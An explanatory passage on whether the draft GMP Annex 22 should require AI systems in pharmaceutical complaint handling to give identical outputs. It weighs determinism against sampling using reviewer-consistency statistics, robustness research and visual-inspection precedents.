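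Draft Annex 22 would sometimes require monitoring reviewers' consistency. Bhandari argues in Pharmaceutical Online that this is harder than testing the model, because most teams have far less practice at it. Medicines makers do have a precedent in visual inspection, which also varies. They already use statistics to validate it, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch notes in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*.

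The same approach works for complaint reviewers. The manufacturer mixes complaints it knows are mislabeled into the ordinary queue and calculates two rates that Beck and colleagues define. Undercorrection is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer approves, and overcorrection is the share of right labels that the reviewer changes. The test needs enough planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

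Agreement between reviewers is a weaker measure. Beck and colleagues warn that it can overstate quality when all the reviewers saw the same suggestion, because they may all have accepted the same mistake. Reviewers should therefore label the comparison sample without seeing the model's answer.

Agreement can still look high by chance. If two reviewers each call 5% of complaints serious, they would agree 90.5% of the time by labelling at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two reviewers agreed on 95% of complaints, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. The manufacturer can also calculate kappa for one reviewer who labels the same complaints twice, some weeks apart, to test the repeatability of its employees' judgments as well as the model's.

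## Whether identical outputs are the right requirement

An employee who labels the same complaints twice, some weeks apart, may well change a few labels, yet GMP rules let employees do critical work. The draft of Annex 22 that PIC/S published would bar a model from critical work for the same inconsistency. The drafters give no reasons, but the purposes of validation suggest four. A test result should remain valid in later use, investigators should be able to reproduce a fault, similar complaints should get similar labels, and a company should be able to compare a system before and after a change.

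### Test results and later use

If a deterministic model labels a test complaint "serious", it will do so every time it receives that text. But customers almost never send the same text twice, so nearly all the complaints the model receives in use will be new. Its score on 100 test complaints is only an estimate of how it will label new ones, as a variable model's score would be, so the manufacturer needs about as many test complaints either way.

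The same is true of the image models the draft would allow. Two photographs of one tablet differ slightly in lighting and noise, so a deterministic model could accept the tablet in the first photograph and reject it in the second without breaking the rule.

The argument is much stronger where inputs recur exactly. If customers complained by filling in a form with five tick boxes, there would be only 32 possible complaints. The manufacturer could test a deterministic system on all 32 and know every answer it would ever give, which no amount of testing could establish for a system whose answers varied.

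For free text, only the rate of errors has to carry over from testing to use. Drapeau describes validation as a claim of continuity, in which the evidence from testing still counts because the system in use later is closely enough connected to the one the company tested. Manufacturers already make that claim for cell-based potency tests, which measure a medicine's strength by its effect on living cells and naturally give varying results. They set limits on the variation and monitor whether the test stays within them.

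### Reproducing a fault

Suppose a patient is harmed after the model labels a complaint "not serious". With a deterministic system, the investigator can rerun the complaint, get the same label, then delete one sentence at a time to find the one that caused the wrong label. Each deletion takes only one run to test.

If the model samples its outputs, the investigator needs many runs for each test. Telling a 45% chance of the output "serious" from a 30% chance would take about 160 runs of each version. It would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs. At 0.2 cents a run, these tests would cost about 64 cents and $6, so variation is only a nuisance when the output is one word. It would be a major obstacle if an expert had to read a long report after every run.

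*Stochastic CHAOS*, the paper that argues hardest against deterministic inference, objects to making repeatable modes the norm but still calls them indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update has broken nothing. A manufacturer that runs an open model can have both sampling and repeatability, because a deterministic server can reproduce sampled answers if the seed is recorded.

### Like complaints and like labels

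A customer would have reason to object if the manufacturer dismissed their complaint when an identically worded one had counted as serious the day before. Variation also lets people try again until they get the answer they want. If a complaint has a 55% chance of being labeled "not serious", an employee who wanted that label would have a 98% chance of getting it at least once in five runs.

Requiring identical outputs would prevent both problems only when the texts are identical. A deterministic model could still label "my tongue swelled up after the second tablet" as serious and "after tablet two my tongue got big" as not serious, and would give those same labels every time.

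*Stochastic CHAOS* measured how rewording test items affects language models' accuracy. The researchers gave 17 models four standard language tests: whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same, whether a sentence answers a question, and whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. They then made three altered sets of the test items without changing the correct answers. One set was paraphrased, one had small changes such as swapped synonyms or tenses, and one was rewritten by a language model to be confusing. Their robustness ratio is the average accuracy on the three altered sets divided by the accuracy on the original set, so a ratio of 1 means that rewording did not lower average accuracy.

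With greedy decoding, Claude's ratios were between 0.79 and 0.82 on the four tests. At a ratio of 0.80, a model that got 90% of the original items right would get 72% of the altered ones right. Some of the rewrites were deliberately confusing, so ordinary differences in how customers word things would probably reduce accuracy less. The models are also several generations old.

Even so, a manufacturer would learn more about equal treatment by rewording complaints than by rerunning them. It could have employees write each of 100 complaints in five ways, ask a second person to confirm that the versions mean the same thing, and count how many of the 100 sets get the same label for all five versions.

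The paper also warns against treating one fixed answer per question as the standard. Its example is GLUE, the benchmark the four tests come from. Models reached human-level scores on it within about two years, but researchers later found that modest rewording made those scores drop sharply. The complaint team could make a similar mistake by editing the instruction until a deterministic model passed every test complaint. The final test should therefore use complaints that were not used during the editing.

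### Comparing a system before and after a change

If a system is deterministic, a single changed answer to a stored complaint proves that something has changed. A variable system can still be compared with its successor, but only with a statistical test, which can miss small shifts.

That extra sensitivity is only partly useful. A security update that altered the rounding might flip the labels of a few nearly tied complaints without changing the error rate. To find out whether the new version was good enough, the manufacturer would still have to test it on several hundred complaints, about as many for a deterministic model as for a variable one.

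### Rare answers that greedy decoding hides

*Stochastic CHAOS* mainly argues that a single greedy answer hides both what a model can do and what can go wrong. To test the first part, the paper also samples ten answers to each item at a temperature of 0.7 and takes the majority label. Claude's robustness ratios rose to between 0.85 and 0.91, and DeepSeek's were between 0.85 and 0.93. Sampling did better than greedy decoding for almost every model and test.

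This experiment compares ten answers with one, so it is better evidence that voting helps than that randomness does. On a repeatable server with a fixed seed, the ten samples would be the same on every run, so a system that reported only their majority answer would give identical outputs for identical inputs.

It is also surprising that voting helped so much. If a model answers with a single letter, greedy decoding already picks the most probable letter, and a vote among ten samples is a noisier way of finding it. The gain may come from text that the models wrote before the letter. The ratio can also be misleading, because it rises if a model does worse on only the original items. For example, a model that scores 95% on the original items and 76% on the altered ones has a ratio of 0.80, but if its score on the original items fell to 85%, the ratio would rise to 0.89.

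The claim about danger matters more for the complaint system. According to the paper, rare harmful answers appear only when evaluators sample many times and vary the prompts, so a greedy test underestimates the risk. Suppose that, for one complaint, the model had a 1% chance of saying in its sentence of reasons that the customer could safely keep taking a contaminated medicine. Greedy decoding would normally never produce that statement, but 300 samples would have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

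The strength of this objection depends on how the manufacturer runs the approved system. If the system samples in use, a greedy test would miss an error that customers will eventually see. If the system uses greedy decoding on a repeatable server, the sentence will never appear for that complaint. But a slightly different complaint could make the harmful sentence the most probable, and the model would then write it every time. A manufacturer should therefore sample during validation even if it plans to use greedy decoding, because the samples show which complaints are close to producing a dangerous answer.

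Repeatability can also help an attacker. According to the paper, a prompt that gets past a deterministic model's safeguards once will do so reliably.

### Inspectors who don't repeat themselves

GMP already relies on a safety check that can give different results when repeated. Manufacturers of injections inspect filled containers for visible particles, such as bits of glass or fibre, which can cause blood clots and infections. *Visual Inspection of Injections*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia's (USP) quality standards for medicines, states that "Visual inspection is a probabilistic process". The chance of spotting a particle depends on the particle, the product and the container.

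FDA's *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021), a draft guidance, repeats the point but still tells manufacturers that they must inspect every container by a qualified method and reject any in which they find particles. An inspector might pass a vial in the morning and reject it in the afternoon, so the guidance also recommends studies to establish what size of particle trained people can detect reproducibly.

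In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, a personal opinion piece on ISPE's blog, Klimas argues that regulators should treat AI the same way. The industry uses Knapp tests to compare inspection machines with people. Inspectors examine the same containers many times to estimate how likely each one is to be rejected. The containers that people reject at least 70% of the time form the group that a machine has to catch. If people rejected five such containers 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the time, their average would be 88%, and the machine would have to do at least as well.

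The manufacturer could use this method for complaints. Several employees would repeatedly label the same 200 complaints without seeing the model's answers, and the model would have to catch those they usually label serious at least as often as they do. This would leave out dangers that employees seldom recognise, so the manufacturer should add complaints that later investigation showed to be serious.

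The comparison has limits, some of which Klimas concedes. A model's failures can be more abrupt, more systemic and harder to anticipate than a person's. A tired inspector might miss particles on one line for an afternoon, while a faulty model update could affect every complaint from every country at once. Regulators also try to reduce variation among inspectors. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA's draft calls for certified inspectors and for formal training to "help minimize variability". Engineers can make some software give repeatable outputs, which nobody can do perfectly with human eyes, so the precedent doesn't show that regulators should accept variation that a company could remove.

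### What can be said for the strict rule

Random sampling does add avoidable errors. At a temperature of 1, the clear complaint in the first section gets the right label 98.2% of the time, so the model would miss about 18 of every 1,000 serious complaints like it. Greedy decoding would miss none of these, but it would label the borderline complaint "not serious" every time instead of 55% of the time. With 1,000 clear cases and 20 borderline ones, all truly serious, sampling would miss about 29 and greedy decoding 20. This is a good argument for removing randomness where a company can, but customers can't turn sampling off for the newest hosted models from Anthropic and Google.

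The rule would do little to help small manufacturers that lack the data for statistical testing, though its defenders can also argue that it would. A company that gets 400 complaints a year, 5% of them serious, sees 20 serious ones a year and would need 15 years to collect the 300 that would support a claim of catching 99%. A deterministic language model would need the same 300 because it too has to handle complaints it hasn't seen. The rule would save the company only the repeated runs, which cost little. At fewer than two complaints per working day, an employee could read them all.

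The most persuasive reply is that the draft's condition applies only to critical uses, where one rare error can kill someone. But tests of a few hundred cases can't rule out an error that occurs once in 10,000 complaints, even if the language model is deterministic, because its rare errors depend on unusual wording instead of random sampling. The argument therefore supports keeping both kinds of model out of the most dangerous decisions. Klimas would accept something close to that, suggesting possible exceptions for irreversible decisions to release a batch and for fully autonomous controls with no independent check.

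### Who holds which view

Cuddy's interview with O'Connell made clear that the Annex 22 drafters are no longer firmly committed to requiring identical outputs. The questions in EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* leave room for some exclusions to remain for other reasons. One question is whether the safeguards for some uses might take so much effort that companies shouldn't use generative AI for them at all.

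Industry bodies want rules based on risk. ISPE, which asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses, also suggested different ways to measure them, including the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome (1 or 0). A model that gave "serious" a 90% probability would score 0.01 if the complaint was serious and 0.81 if it wasn't, so a confident mistake gives a much worse score.

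*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from IFPMA, the global federation of research-based drug companies, calls the draft annex very prescriptive and restrictive. It argues that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people because the tools are less familiar. To apply the same standard to both, companies would first have to measure how well people perform. IFPMA also notes that the EU's annexes are regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S.

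EFPIA, which represents research-based drug companies in Europe, called for risk-based AI rules in October 2024, before the draft appeared. According to EMA's agenda for the June workshop, EFPIA's representatives led the session on how to allow probabilistic models. PDA, an association of specialists in making sterile medicines, submitted comments on the draft in October 2025 and led the session on technical reliability. Neither is evidence of its view on the identical-output condition.

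Thinking Machines treats varying output at temperature zero as a defect with a known cause and fix, and calls reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress". Its researchers were writing about engineering and research, not about what regulators should require. The position in *Stochastic CHAOS* is partly compatible with theirs, although the paper presents it as the opposite. The paper argues that the output distribution should stay stable, so that variation reflects the model's uncertainty and not numerical noise. Batch-invariant kernels remove that noise. The main disagreement is over whether a model should normally give one fixed answer.

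Drapeau thinks the debate should instead focus on testing the reviewer and the model together. He compares this to the trial runs that makers of sterile medicines carry out, in which operators fill containers with microbial growth medium instead of the product, and the room, equipment and operators pass or fail together. A company would likewise test a particular reviewer working with a particular model version on a particular task, and reassess the combination whenever any part of it changed. A model that always gave the same answer would still need this test, because the result also depends on whether the reviewer notices wrong answers.
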